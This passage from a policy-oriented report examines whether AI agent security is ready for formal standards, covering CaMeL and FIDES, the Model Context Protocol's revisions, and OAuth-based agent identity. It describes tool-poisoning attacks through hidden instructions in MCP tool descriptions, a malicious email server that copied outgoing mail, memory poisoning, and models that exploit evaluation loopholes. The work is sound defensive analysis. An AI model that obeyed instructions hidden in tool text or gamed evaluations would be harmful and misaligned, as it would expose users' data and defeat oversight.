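All three agents in the demonstration would pass a standard's control that required CaMeL in each agent. The assessor would have to examine the whole system, and do so again whenever the customer connected another agent. CaMeL's protection holds up much better after a change of model than a measured attack success rate does, but it depends on an architecture that developers are still changing.

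### Benchmark results and costs

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, using OpenAI's o3 model, solved 77% of the tasks on AgentDojo, against 84% for an undefended agent. None of the injection attacks that CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. The protected agent used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, so a developer who pays by the token would pay nearly three times as much for each task. A bank might accept that cost and the loss of about one in twelve of the tasks the agent could otherwise do, but a company selling a cheap personal assistant might not.

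Peters-Gill and colleagues repeated the comparison in October 2026 with a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents. They ran 949 attacks on each model in each arrangement.

| Model | Attack success rate without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
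| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL clearly helps the older GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With GPT-5.5 it had nothing left to improve, so a buyer who relied on this test would see CaMeL's drawbacks and no benefit. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed. CaMeL's main advantage is against attacks that nobody has written yet, which a fixed benchmark can't include.

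CaMeL reduced usefulness more on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks in which a coordinating agent directs four specialists. It lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points. The two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost an average of 13.4 points with CaMeL and less than one more point with Multi-CaMeL, apparently because better models write better plans.

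Ilia Shumailov worked on both CaMeL and this study, so the results are not a fully independent replication. The researchers ran every test without security policies. The attack success rates therefore measure how well CaMeL keeps agents to their plans, and the losses in usefulness don't include anything a policy would have blocked.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL independently in *AgentDyn* and reached a much less favourable conclusion. They argue that AgentDojo suits designs that fix a plan at the start, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. For example, an agent asked to pay a bill in a named file can plan both steps, reading the file and sending the money, before it opens anything.

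AgentDyn has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, all of which require the agent to replan as it works. They take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's. Outside material also contains helpful instructions, such as a notice on a checkout page that the agent has to log in first, so an agent that ignores every outside instruction can't finish these tasks. Li and colleagues found that CaMeL and other defences that rely on an initial plan severely reduced agents' usefulness.

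Hardly any AgentDojo tasks need replanning, while all AgentDyn tasks do. How much CaMeL would limit an agent in an office therefore depends mainly on how many of the requests people make there need replanning. A benchmark can't show this, so a company would have to record what its employees ask for and how often a fixed plan is enough.

Some of the loss will probably remain however good models become. A stronger model can anticipate more possibilities and write a longer program, but it can't determine what request an unopened email contains. If the user tells the assistant to deal with whatever the client wants, the action has to depend on the client's email. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks succeed far more often when the user leaves the action open like this, so these requests most need protection. CaMeL can ask the user to approve the action, but then security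 depends on the user's attention.

A drafter could turn CaMeL's central idea into a requirement such as "Content from untrusted sources shall not determine which tools the agent calls." An assessor could check this by examining the design rather than counting successful attacks. But the requirement would also prohibit the assistant from dealing with the client's email on its own. To justify that, a committee would need to know how many products and customers depend on such behaviour.

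### Who writes the policies

Someone has to decide which addresses may receive a contract and which payments need approval. Willison quotes the CaMeL paper's warning that users must write and maintain these policies, and that frequent requests for approval wear people down until they agree to everything. He finds the permission settings of Amazon's cloud service hard even after two decades of work on application security, and most users of an email assistant have far less practice.

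Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, notes that an error in a policy can create a vulnerability or break a legitimate function. For example, a contact list that includes a former client's abandoned address would allow the contract to be sent there, and one that omits a new client would block a message the user wants to send.

CaMeL also checks its policies against only one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants its agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket before finishing. No single call breaks this rule, so a check before each call is not a natural way to express it. Another rule might require approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect the missing approval only when the agent tried to disconnect the computer, perhaps after a long and expensive investigation.

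Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the program before it runs. It converts the plan into a diagram of possible states, and a tool called a model checker searches every path through the diagram for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the privileged model can use that path to repair the plan. The method sometimes rejects a safe plan because it simplifies how loops behave. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that features of Python, such as its error handling, also make programs hard to analyse in advance and prevent strong guarantees about where information flows.

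The greatest problem policies pose for a standard is that they vary between customers. Peters-Gill and colleagues left them out of their tests because any selection would have been arbitrary and would have affected the results. Two laboratories testing the same assistant would also have to choose which policies to use. The standard could specify a set for the test, but customers with different policies could then learn little about their own setup from a certificate.

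### FIDES and the design patterns

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft researchers that doesn't need a complete plan at the start. The agent chooses one step at a time, as ordinary agents do, and FIDES labels all data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is. If the agent reads an untrusted email directly, everything it does next counts as untrusted, and a policy can stop it from sending files.

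FIDES avoids unnecessary restrictions by hiding data. It stores an untrusted email under a label, so the agent can handle the email without reading it. When the agent needs one fact from the email, a quarantined model can extract it in a fixed format, such as a date or a yes-or-no answer, that leaves very little room for an attacker's instruction.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. It also completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner with GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. But without policy checks, practical attacks succeeded against every design Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES. The labels inform decisions, but someone still has to write the rules that use them.

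*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) recommends accepting narrower agents. Its eleven authors came from organisations including IBM, ETH Zurich, Google and Microsoft, according to a June 2025 post by Willison. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to provide reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. The patterns share the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

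An assistant that only summarises email and cannot send anything would satisfy this principle. A standard for such a product could be short and easy to check. But customers who want an assistant to answer their clients would have to buy a product the standard doesn't cover.

### The search for use outside the laboratory

Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* praises CaMeL's architecture but states that no production-grade implementation exists. The article is weak evidence about December 2026 because it is undated and Sophos is a security vendor. But the research published during 2026 is consistent with that claim. Li, Ma and Peters-Gill, each with colleagues, used benchmarks, and Nikolaou and colleagues used benchmark tasks and test workflows from security operations.

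Researchers have also barely begun to test such systems with attacks designed to defeat them. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds agent security tools, tested a related defence called Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of permissions. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The adaptive attack tried to disguise a harmful action as a routine one, which may also have made it less persuasive to the agent. The results are encouraging, but the test covered one small model and one type of attack, far less scrutiny than Nasr and colleagues gave to filters and trained models.

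The test is more informative about how such checks affect the agent's work. With Progent, the agent completed 27% of tasks while under attack, down from 45%, and each task required about fifteen times as many model calls. A stronger model might do much better. A committee considering whether to require such checks would have to decide whether companies should expect results closer to these or to the far smaller losses that CaMeL's designers reported.

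Reviews suggest that the shortage extends across the wider literature. In *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 on the security of AI agents, only 12% of which dealt with agents that use tools. They gave the papers an average of 4.1 out of 5 for describing the threat clearly and 2.9 for real-world applicability, the lowest of their four ratings.

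They also counted 3.9 papers on attacks for every paper on defence. Li and colleagues, however, found that 79% of the work in recent papers from leading conferences concerned defences. The two teams counted different collections of papers, so neither count establishes whether the field neglects defence. Both teams found a gap between the research and practical use, which more papers of the same kind would not close.

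A much larger review, carried out by Lancaster University researchers for the UK government, reached a similar conclusion about agents after examining more than 9,100 sources on AI security since 2020. The university's *Lancaster researchers identify ‘blind spots’ in AI security research* lists the infrastructure beneath generative and agentic systems among five areas that need more work, and describes significant gaps in research on agents. The review covered peer-reviewed literature, which takes time to appear, so it probably understates the most recent work, and a standards committee that prefers peer-reviewed evidence has the same problem.

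*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) rated the maturity of seven kinds of defence for agents that can carry out cyberattacks. Only one, using language models to test other language models, was rated as deployed. Two were rated as emerging, and the other four, including privilege separation, the category closest to CaMeL, were still at the research stage. Siddik based the ratings on published work and did not try to list every control in use, so a company's private system would not appear.

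Testing before release can't fully replace evidence from use. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. This is a serious problem for defences that rely on the model's own behaviour, but less so for CaMeL, because its interpreter enforces the same rules in both settings. However, a laboratory can't reproduce how people will use CaMeL, including the policies they write, the requests they approve without reading and the tasks they abandon because the assistant refuses.

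### Does everyone wait for everyone else?

One explanation for the missing evidence is that developers have little reason to pay for a protection that buyers don't yet demand. Buyers are waiting for a standard that specifies which protections to demand, and standards committees are waiting for results from deployments, which developers could produce.

Buyers care about security. Red Hat, which sells software to businesses, wrote in August that a lack of confidence in security is a main reason many AI pilot projects fail to reach production. A developer with a real guarantee should therefore have a selling point. But few customers can tell a guarantee about control flow from a filter that stopped 99% of the attacks in a test, and no certificate exists to show them the difference.

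The committees' caution is also reasonable. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective measures if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait. If a standard had required CaMeL in 2025 on the strength of AgentDojo, it would have applied to agents that need to replan and to teams of agents, where later research found serious problems. Waiting has avoided that mistake but hasn't produced any field results.

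CaMeL is also hard to deploy because no single company controls everything it needs, and each party involved can reasonably wait for the others to act. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes agent security as a responsibility shared by model developers, deployers, tool providers and users. The agent's developer has to supply CaMeL's interpreter. Tool providers have to describe exactly what their tools return, because the privileged model writes its program before seeing any results. The customer has to write policies, and the user has to approve exceptions.

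Even a voluntary standard could change these incentives. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, expect courts to treat a voluntary NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care, and insurers and government purchasers to adopt it. They also warn that requiring an enforcement layer could give a lasting advantage to the company whose design it resembles. A committee would therefore need evidence on several designs, and there is too little on CaMeL and FIDES.

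Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) announced that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents, although no formal standard required it. A toolkit supplier can spread the cost of development over many customers, so it can justify the investment more easily than the maker of one email assistant can. According to the announcement, most agents in production rely on a defensive instruction to the model or a hand-written list of permitted actions.

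The release makes it possible to collect field evidence but doesn't provide any. Microsoft's documentation describes FIDES as middleware, software that sits between the agent and its tools and attaches the labels automatically. Developers still have to choose to use it, label their data sources correctly and set the policies. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the deployed version treats a source without a label as trusted, so a single omission can let a stranger's email through. A standards committee would want to know how often developers make that mistake.

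Model training is a second test of the circular explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI spend heavily on making their models resist prompt injection and publish the results, again without a standard that requires it. So developers will pay for security when the product stays as useful. CaMeL's absence from the market probably has less to do with the lack of a standard than with the tasks it prevents agents from completing.

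If lost usefulness is the main obstacle, designs like CaMeL should appear first in narrow jobs such as paying approved invoices, where an agent can plan every step in advance. If they don't appear even there, the circular explanation becomes more convincing. A pilot in an accounts department could test this by recording how many payments the policies blocked, how many of those were legitimate, and how often employees approved payments they should have refused.

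## The Model Context Protocol and the speed of change in agent design

CaMeL can protect an agent only if its interpreter knows which tools the agent has and what they return. Many agents now get this information through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an industry specification that Anthropic released in November 2024. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, calls it the de facto standard for communication between AI services. MCP's maintainers have published four more versions since its release, so it is a good test of the common explanation that formal standards are lacking because agents change too fast. The explanation holds for some parts of an agent, but other parts have hardly changed since 2024.

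### How a tool's description reaches the model

With the Model Context Protocol, a mailbox, a calendar and a file store can all offer their functions in the same format, so the developer of an email assistant does not have to write separate code to connect it to each one.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines three roles. The host is the application the user runs, here the email assistant. It holds the conversation, works with the model and enforces security policies. A server is a program that offers tools, such as searching a mailbox or sending a file, and may run on the user's computer or on another company's machines. A client is the part of the host that communicates with one server, so an assistant with three servers has three clients. A server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see inside other servers.

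The client asks its server for a list of tools. Each entry contains a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs the tool accepts:

```
name:         send_file
description:  Send a file to an email address.
inputs:       file, address
```

The host adds these entries to the model's input, and the model uses the descriptions to decide which tool fits the user's request. If it chooses `send_file`, the client sends the server the file and the address, and the model receives the result. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) also allows, but doesn't require, a server to specify the format of its results. Knowing the format would help CaMeL plan.

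### Attacks through tool descriptions

A server's operator writes its tool descriptions, and the model reads them in the same text as the user's request. A malicious operator can therefore hide instructions in a description. Willison credits Invariant Labs with describing this attack, known as tool poisoning, and notes that users normally don't see the descriptions.

Suppose the user adds a free currency converter to the email assistant. The converter can't access the user's files, but its description could contain instructions for the model to misuse the assistant's file tool. Keeping the servers apart doesn't prevent this, because the host puts all their descriptions into one input. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server alongside a trusted one for WhatsApp, and the malicious tool descriptions led the client to expose the user's messages. The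 server gave a harmless description at installation and changed it after its second use, so a user who carefully checked the original would have found nothing wrong.

CaMeL would not reliably stop this attack, because it treats tool descriptions as trusted when it plans. Chu traced every attack on tools in the survey to "principal trust inversion", in which the agent gives a tool's text the authority of a user or developer.

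The host can detect changed descriptions without relying on the model's judgement. It can store a hash, a short fingerprint of the description the user approved, and ask again if the description changes. *MCP Security I*, an online course, recommends storing these hashes. An assessor could test this defence by changing a description and seeing whether the host asks for approval. But honest servers also update their descriptions, so users could tire of these requests as they do of CaMeL's. The NSA reports that a server the user has already connected can often gain new capabilities without new approval.

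In September 2025, a malicious package called postmark-mcp contained an attack in its server code. It posed as the official integration for Postmark, a service companies use to send email. Early versions worked normally, but an update secretly copied outgoing emails to an outside address. According to *MCP Security I*, Postmark published a security bulletin about the impersonation.

Neither a prompt injection filter nor CaMeL would have helped, because the model called the right tool with the right address and the server added the hidden copy afterwards. Running the server in a sandbox, which restricts what it can do, would not have helped much either, because an email server must be able to send email. The most useful protections are older ones for software supply chains, such as verifying who published a package and reviewing updates before installing them. A standard could require these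 without settling any question about language models.

### Five versions in 21 months

MCP's designers originally intended it for a single application communicating with a server on the same computer, according to *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026). Most of the later security changes concern servers that a client reaches over the internet. The table's entry for November 2025 comes from *Supported Protocol Version*, a software library's documentation, and the other entries come from the change lists in Model Context Protocol (2025) and Model Context Protocol (2026).

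| Version | Days since the last version | Authorisation and security | Features removed or marked for removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | | No comprehensive authorisation framework | |
| 26 March 2025 | 141 | First framework, based on OAuth 2.1; labels for read-only and destructive tools | First method of connecting to remote servers |
| 18 June 2025 | 84 | Tokens tied to a named server; page of security advice | Combining several requests in one message |
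| 25 November 2025 | 160 | More ways to find the service that issues tokens; permissions granted in stages | |
| 28 July 2026 | 245 | Check on who issued a token; credentials tied to their issuer | Sessions, Roots, dynamic client registration |

OAuth is an older standard that lets a program use someone's account by presenting a token, a credential that another service issued, instead of the person's password. The June 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol requires a client to name the server it wants a token for, so that malicious servers cannot obtain other servers' tokens (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The check added in July 2026 addresses a related attack, in which a client mistakes one token-issuing service for another.

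The biggest change in July 2026 was mainly about capacity. Until then, a client could open a session with a server and identify its later requests with a session number. A company running a server on many machines had to send each user back to the same machine or give all the machines access to shared records. Every request now carries the information the server needs, so any machine can answer it. Akamai, which sells internet security services, found that the change also eliminated protocol-level session hijacking, in which an attacker takes over someone else's session.

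The protocol dropped some features before a standards committee could have written rules for them. The March 2025 version let clients combine several requests in one message, and the June version removed this feature 84 days later.

### Advice that went out of date

In January 2026, the Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards consortium OASIS Open, approved the white paper *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security*. The paper describes each connection as a session and includes among its controls Roots, the host's feature for specifying which folders a server should work in. Six months later, MCP's maintainers removed sessions from the protocol and marked Roots for removal.

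imolloy, in *Update MCP Security Whitepaper for 2026-07-28*, listed what the coalition had to revise, including its advice on sessions, authorisation, Roots and error codes. The list doesn't mention tool poisoning, impersonated packages or people who approve requests without reading them, all of which the white paper covers. The new version therefore made much of the advice about particular mechanisms obsolete, while the advice about these attacks still applied.

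The NSA's guidance became outdated even faster. Published in May 2026, it warns about session hijacking, but on 21 May the protocol's maintainers locked the release candidate that removed sessions (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Developers who still use older versions need the earlier advice, and the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* refers them to an older page for it. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, reported in September that most published guides did not yet reflect the change in how clients register.

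A formal standard that copied this advice would have had the same problem, and correcting it would have required another round of drafts and approval.

### Who decides, and how quickly

In December 2025 Anthropic transferred MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. Anyone can take an idea to a working group, which helps turn it into a proposal, and a group of developers called the Core Maintainers decides which proposals go into the next version of the specification. Since the July 2026 version, a proposal needs a matching test before it can become final. MCP therefore already has the repeatable tests that many agent defences lack, at least for the messages that clients and servers exchange.

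Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026), in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, announced a schedule of two versions a year, in March and September. Planning starts eight months before each release, and reviews begin two months later. Proposals must be final two and a half months before publication, and late ones wait for the next version. The next release is due on 30 March 2027.

The first five versions of MCP appeared about five months apart on average. NIST's post-quantum competition lasted nearly eight years, long enough for fifteen versions of MCP on the new schedule. Much of that time went into research, so the year between NIST's draft and final standards is a fairer comparison. If a draft standard for MCP had been published in August 2025 and followed the same timetable, the final standard would have taken effect in August 2026. By then, MCP had gone through two new versions, the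 second of which had no sessions.

MCP is also becoming more predictable. Its maintainers now keep a feature for at least twelve months after marking it for removal. In *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026) expects the July changes to last until at least mid-2027. A year is still short for a standards committee, but it gives developers and assessors time to adjust.

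### What MCP requires and what it leaves to others

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) contains detailed rules for tokens but makes authorisation itself optional. The July 2026 version and its security advice treat the main protections as follows.

| Protection | Status |
|---|---|
| Requiring authorisation to use a server | Optional |
| Rejecting tokens issued for another server | Required where authorisation is in use |
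| Keeping each issuer's credentials separate | Required where authorisation is in use |
| Distrusting labels such as "read-only" from untrusted servers | Required |
| Validating tool inputs and sanitising outputs | Required, in general terms |
| Showing the full command before a one-click installation of a local server | Required |
| Running a local server in a sandbox | Recommended |
| Letting a person refuse a tool call | Recommended |
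| Showing the user a tool's inputs before a call | Recommended |
| Logging the use of tools | Recommended |
| Checking tool descriptions for hidden instructions | Left to the application |
| Deciding which servers to trust | Left to the application |

The most precise requirements concern credentials. A tester can check one by sending a server a token issued for somebody else and seeing whether the server rejects it. The requirement to sanitise outputs is much less useful to an assessor. If an email server removed code from its results but still passed on a sentence telling the assistant to send a contract, two assessors could disagree about whether it had complied.

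A host could use the label for read-only tools to decide which calls need the user's approval, but a protocol cannot guarantee that the label is accurate, because a malicious server can put it on any tool. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the maintainers compromised by calling such labels hints and letting each client decide how much weight to give them.

NSA quotes the project's explanation for leaving much of this to applications: "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level." The protocol governs messages, and a server that receives a request can't detect whether the host prompted the user first. But this is only part of the explanation, because the security advice requires a consent dialog before one-click installation, which the protocol can't enforce either. Requiring a person to approve every tool call would also be more limiting than requiring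 that dialog, since it would rule out agents that work unattended.

Assessors for a formal standard would examine the whole product, so they could run the email assistant, ask it to send a file and see whether a request for approval appears. They could also catch developers who ignore existing requirements. Without certification, a developer can leave out a security check and still have a product that connects. WorkOS describes two of the token rules, one of them compulsory since June 2025, as still widely omitted.

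### What changed and what stayed the same

The claim that agents change too fast to standardise is strongest for the ways they connect, remember, delegate and work unattended. MCP has replaced its method of connecting to remote servers and has dropped sessions. Agents have also gained memory that lasts between conversations, which creates new risks. Chu describes MINJA, an attack that planted false memories through ordinary queries 98.2% of the time. The number of surveyed papers on memory attacks that span several sessions rose from three to six in the final year of Chu's search.

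Agents also increasingly start other agents and divide work among them. In *NIST RFI Response*, submitted on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a policy organisation, Mallah (2026) recommends limiting how many agents an agent can start, but says that research on detecting harmful coordination among agents is at an early stage, with no validated method. Older protections are also less suited to long unattended work. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that OAuth deployments often assume fairly short interactions, while an agent may work for a long time and need further permissions along the way. MCP added experimental support for long tasks in November 2025 and redesigned it in the next version.

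The basic arrangement has nevertheless stayed the same. An agent still chooses from a list of named tools with descriptions, uses credentials somebody gave it, and reads text from people it shouldn't obey. The Coalition for Secure AI's white paper divides MCP's threats into 7 specific to it, 8 known threats that take a different or stronger form in MCP, and 19 conventional ones. More than half of the listed threats therefore don't depend on anything new about MCP, although some of the 7 may do more damage than most of the 19.

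This supports basing standards on the stable parts. A control that said "The host shall use Roots to limit a server's access to folders" would already need rewriting. "A server shall be able to reach only the folders the user has approved" would still apply, and an assessor could test it by trying to open another folder. The same applies to sessions. A server that needs to remember something, such as a half-written email, can now give the client an identifier to include in later requests. An attacker who steals the identifier may be able to reach the draft. Under the project's security advice, servers must not treat possession of the identifier as proof of identity. A rule that "no identifier alone shall give access to a user's data" would cover both versions.

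A requirement can survive every revision only because it is vague. MCP requires servers to "implement proper access controls", which will probably never become obsolete, but an assessor cannot tell what counts as proper. The rule about tokens for other servers is more useful because it is precise and has still remained valid since June 2025, through two later versions.

A second difficulty is that certifying only the stable parts would miss some risks. An agent's tools and credentials could pass every check while its memory contains a note planted by an attacker. Mallah warns that a framework that certifies individual agents but ignores their behaviour as a group would create a false sense of security. A certificate for the stable parts would have to state clearly that it didn't cover memory or teams of agents, and buyers would have to notice those exclusions.

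But rapid change can't explain why standards lack requirements for protections that have stayed the same. Mallah describes permission limits and action logs as conceptually mature and well established in cybersecurity, yet severely underused in agents. A standards committee could work on these now and leave memory and coordination until researchers have better tests.

### When a weak choice spreads

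Mallah argues that, because the problem is so urgent, "de facto standards can be nearly as useful as formalized standards". A security improvement to MCP can reach a large number of developers almost at once. *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits for building with MCP, and according to Kale, all four kits supported the July version by the end of its first day.

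Weak security choices spread just as quickly. The NSA concluded that MCP's adoption had outpaced its security model, and compared MCP to early web protocols, which also gave developers a lot of freedom and little guidance on safety. Many MCP products have no authentication. Once other products depend on a weak design, the maintainers can't remove it without breaking those products.

The July check on who issued a token shows the problem. A client has to compare the issuer's name with the one it expected, but the issuer doesn't have to send its name. If the name is missing and the issuer hasn't announced that it will send one, the client continues without the protection. The maintainers expect to make the name compulsory in a later version. Dynamic client registration also still works, for services that don't support its replacement. The connection method that MCP replaced in March 2025 was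 still in the specification in July 2026.

Wide adoption has slowed such corrections but hasn't stopped them. The maintainers added an authorisation framework within five months of the first version, and they later removed sessions even though many products relied on them. Akamai and Kale both point out that the July version also moved more security work to individual developers. Each server that issues its own identifiers now has to check that each identifier belongs to the person using it, so one developer's mistake can expose that server's users even when the protocol is sound.

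The part of MCP with the most precise requirements is likely to change further. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists agent identity and security for businesses among the priorities for coming versions.

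## Agent identity and authorisation, where older standards already exist

The Model Context Protocol's maintainers could write precise rules about credentials because they built on OAuth, which has been a formal standard since 2012. Identity is therefore a good test of the claim that agent security lacks standards because its techniques are immature. If immaturity is the main obstacle, usable requirements should exist for identity before they exist for filters or for CaMeL. They do exist for an agent that works directly for one person inside one company, but they are incomplete for agents that pass work to other agents. Forkast's *What is agent identity* (2026) reports that no standards body had ratified a single standard for agent identity by mid-2026.

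### Authentication, authorisation and delegation

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorisation determines what they may do. Delegation lets one party use some of another's authority, as when an employee lets a colleague collect their parcel. The email assistant needs all three, because the company's file service has to check that the request comes from the assistant, that the user asked the assistant to act, and which files the user allowed it to open.

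The quickest way to connect an assistant to a file service is to give it the user's password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, describes this as a common pattern. When the assistant logs in this way, the service can't tell it from the user. If the assistant deletes a folder, the log shows that the user did it, and the user has to change the password to stop the assistant.

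Some companies instead give all their agents one shared service account. DataRobot's *What a first-class agent identity actually is* points out that the agents then look identical in the logs, and that nobody can cut off one without cutting off the rest. Both problems disappear if each agent has its own identity and a separate record of whom it is working for.

### How an OAuth token carries permission

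With OAuth, the assistant presents a token instead of the user's password. To get one, it sends the user to an authorisation server, which the company or its identity supplier runs. The user signs in there, sees what the assistant is asking for and approves it. The server then issues the assistant an access token, a signed record with contents like these:

```
on behalf of:  the user
issued to:     email-assistant
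for use at:    file-service
scope:         read files
expires:       09:15
```

The assistant attaches the token to each request. The file service verifies the signature, confirms that the token is for this service and hasn't expired, and checks that the scope allows the request. If an attacker changes "read" to "delete" in the token, the signature is no longer valid. A related standard, OpenID Connect, adds a second token that records who signed in and how.

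An ordinary access token works for anyone who holds it, so a thief who finds one in a log file can use it until it expires. A 2023 extension called Demonstrating Proof of Possession reduces this risk. The assistant keeps a private key and signs each request with it. The token contains a fingerprint of the matching public key, so a stolen token is useless without the private key.

These mechanisms suit formal requirements well. A drafter could write, "Every token an agent presents shall identify the user, the agent and the service, and shall expire within fifteen minutes." An assessor could check this by capturing and reading a token, and two laboratories would get the same answer whatever model the agent used.

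### How SPIFFE identifies a running program

The authorisation server must also verify that the program asking for a token is the real assistant. Many programs prove their identity with an API key, a long password that is stored in a file and can leak. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) removes the need for a stored secret. An open-source project maintains it, so it is an industry specification rather than a formal standard.

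SPIRE, the usual implementation of SPIFFE, runs a small program on each machine. When the assistant requests an identity, this program checks facts that the operating system can confirm, such as which program file is running and under which account. If these match an entry that an administrator has registered, SPIRE issues a short-lived signed document containing a name such as `spiffe://company.example/email-assistant`, and replaces it before it expires. Other programs can verify the document without contacting the assistant's developer.

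SPIFFE identifies a program but not the person it is serving. Identical copies of an assistant often share one name, so copies working for two different people may look the same. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes that a single agent may also act for several people within one task. A company therefore needs SPIFFE or something similar to identify the software, and OAuth to record whose authority the software is using.

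### From the user to the file service

Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the newest contract to a client. The assistant gives the search to a sub-agent, a second agent that specialises in finding documents, and the sub-agent contacts the file service. The user's authority has to pass through two agents.

The assistant could give its own token to the sub-agent. The file service would return the contract, but it would log the request under the assistant's name, with no record of the sub-agent. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, published a better method, called token exchange, in January 2020. The sub-agent presents the assistant's token together with proof of its own identity, and the authorisation server returns a new token that identifies the user as the source of authority, the sub-agent as the current actor and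 the assistant as an earlier one. The server can also narrow the token's scope, so that the sub-agent can read files but not send them.

If every agent in the chain does this, the file service can determine whose authority the request relies on and which agent sent it. The weaknesses concern the other agents in the chain.

| Question | What existing standards provide | Where they fall short |
|---|---|---|
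| Who authorised the request? | The token names the user | An agent that shares its token or password hides the next agent |
| Which agents took part? | The token can list every actor | Only the latest actor counts in the decision to grant access |
| What may the agent do? | The token has a scope | Nothing obliges the server to narrow it at each exchange |
| For what purpose? | A request can describe a specific action | The reason for the action has no standard form that a service can check |
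| For how long? | Each token has an expiry time | Cancelling one token need not cancel those derived from it |

The token exchange standard records earlier actors but excludes them from access decisions. Suppose the company has barred the assistant from salary files but allows the sub-agent to read them. When the assistant asks the sub-agent for a salary file, the file service checks only the sub-agent's permissions and grants the request. The authorisation server could refuse to issue the token, but then the company would have to write a policy for every combination of agents.

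Time causes a similar problem. The user might withdraw permission at 9:05, when the sub-agent already holds a token valid until 9:15. The token exchange standard leaves it to each deployment whether cancelling the original token also cancels the sub-agent's. Short lifetimes limit the damage, but an agent that works overnight then needs a long series of tokens, and something has to decide whether the user would still approve.

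Purpose is the hardest to record. The user wanted one contract sent to one client, but the token allows its holder to read files. The Rich Authorization Requests extension can narrow this to a named file, but only if the assistant can name the file when it requests the token. In the example it can't, because finding the newest contract is the sub-agent's job.

Commercial guides also say that the difficulty begins with chains of agents. NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* says that OAuth can support one party acting for another, but that accountability and scope can fragment once agent A calls B and B calls C. WorkOS tells developers whose products depend on long chains of agents to "expect to pioneer".

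### What the standards bodies are adding

Much of the work on these gaps happens at the IETF and at the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect. The table lists the status of the main specifications. The statuses of unfinished specifications come from NIST's August post, except for OAuth 2.1, which comes from a February 2026 NIST paper.

| Specification | Body | What it adds for the email assistant | Status |
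|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | IETF | Limited access without a password | Published 2012 |
| Token Exchange | IETF | A new token for the sub-agent | Published 2020 |
| Rich Authorization Requests | IETF | Permission for a particular file or action | Published 2023 |
| Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession | IETF | Protection for stolen tokens | Published 2023 |
| OAuth 2.1 | IETF | One updated text in place of OAuth 2.0 and later additions | Draft |
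| WIMSE | IETF | Program identities that work across several systems | Emerging |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | IETF | Access to another application on the strength of the company's sign-in | Emerging |
| Transaction Tokens | IETF | Details of the original request, passed along the chain | In development |
| AuthZEN Authorization API | OpenID Foundation | A common way to ask a separate policy system for a decision | Specification available |

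The published specifications deal with a single agent, request or handover, which are problems that existed before language models. Those still in development deal mostly with chains and with boundaries between systems, problems that agents have made much more common. Immaturity therefore explains quite well why some of the standards are finished and others are not.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI*, an October 2025 white paper from the OpenID Foundation, makes a similar distinction. South, its lead editor, presents it as a guide to existing resources for securing current agents and an agenda for the harder problems of highly autonomous ones. In its March 2026 reply to NIST's wider consultation on agent security, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) added that the identity infrastructure agents depend on is "still maturing in its use and deployment". Companies that need an old, stable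 standard may therefore have installed only part of it.

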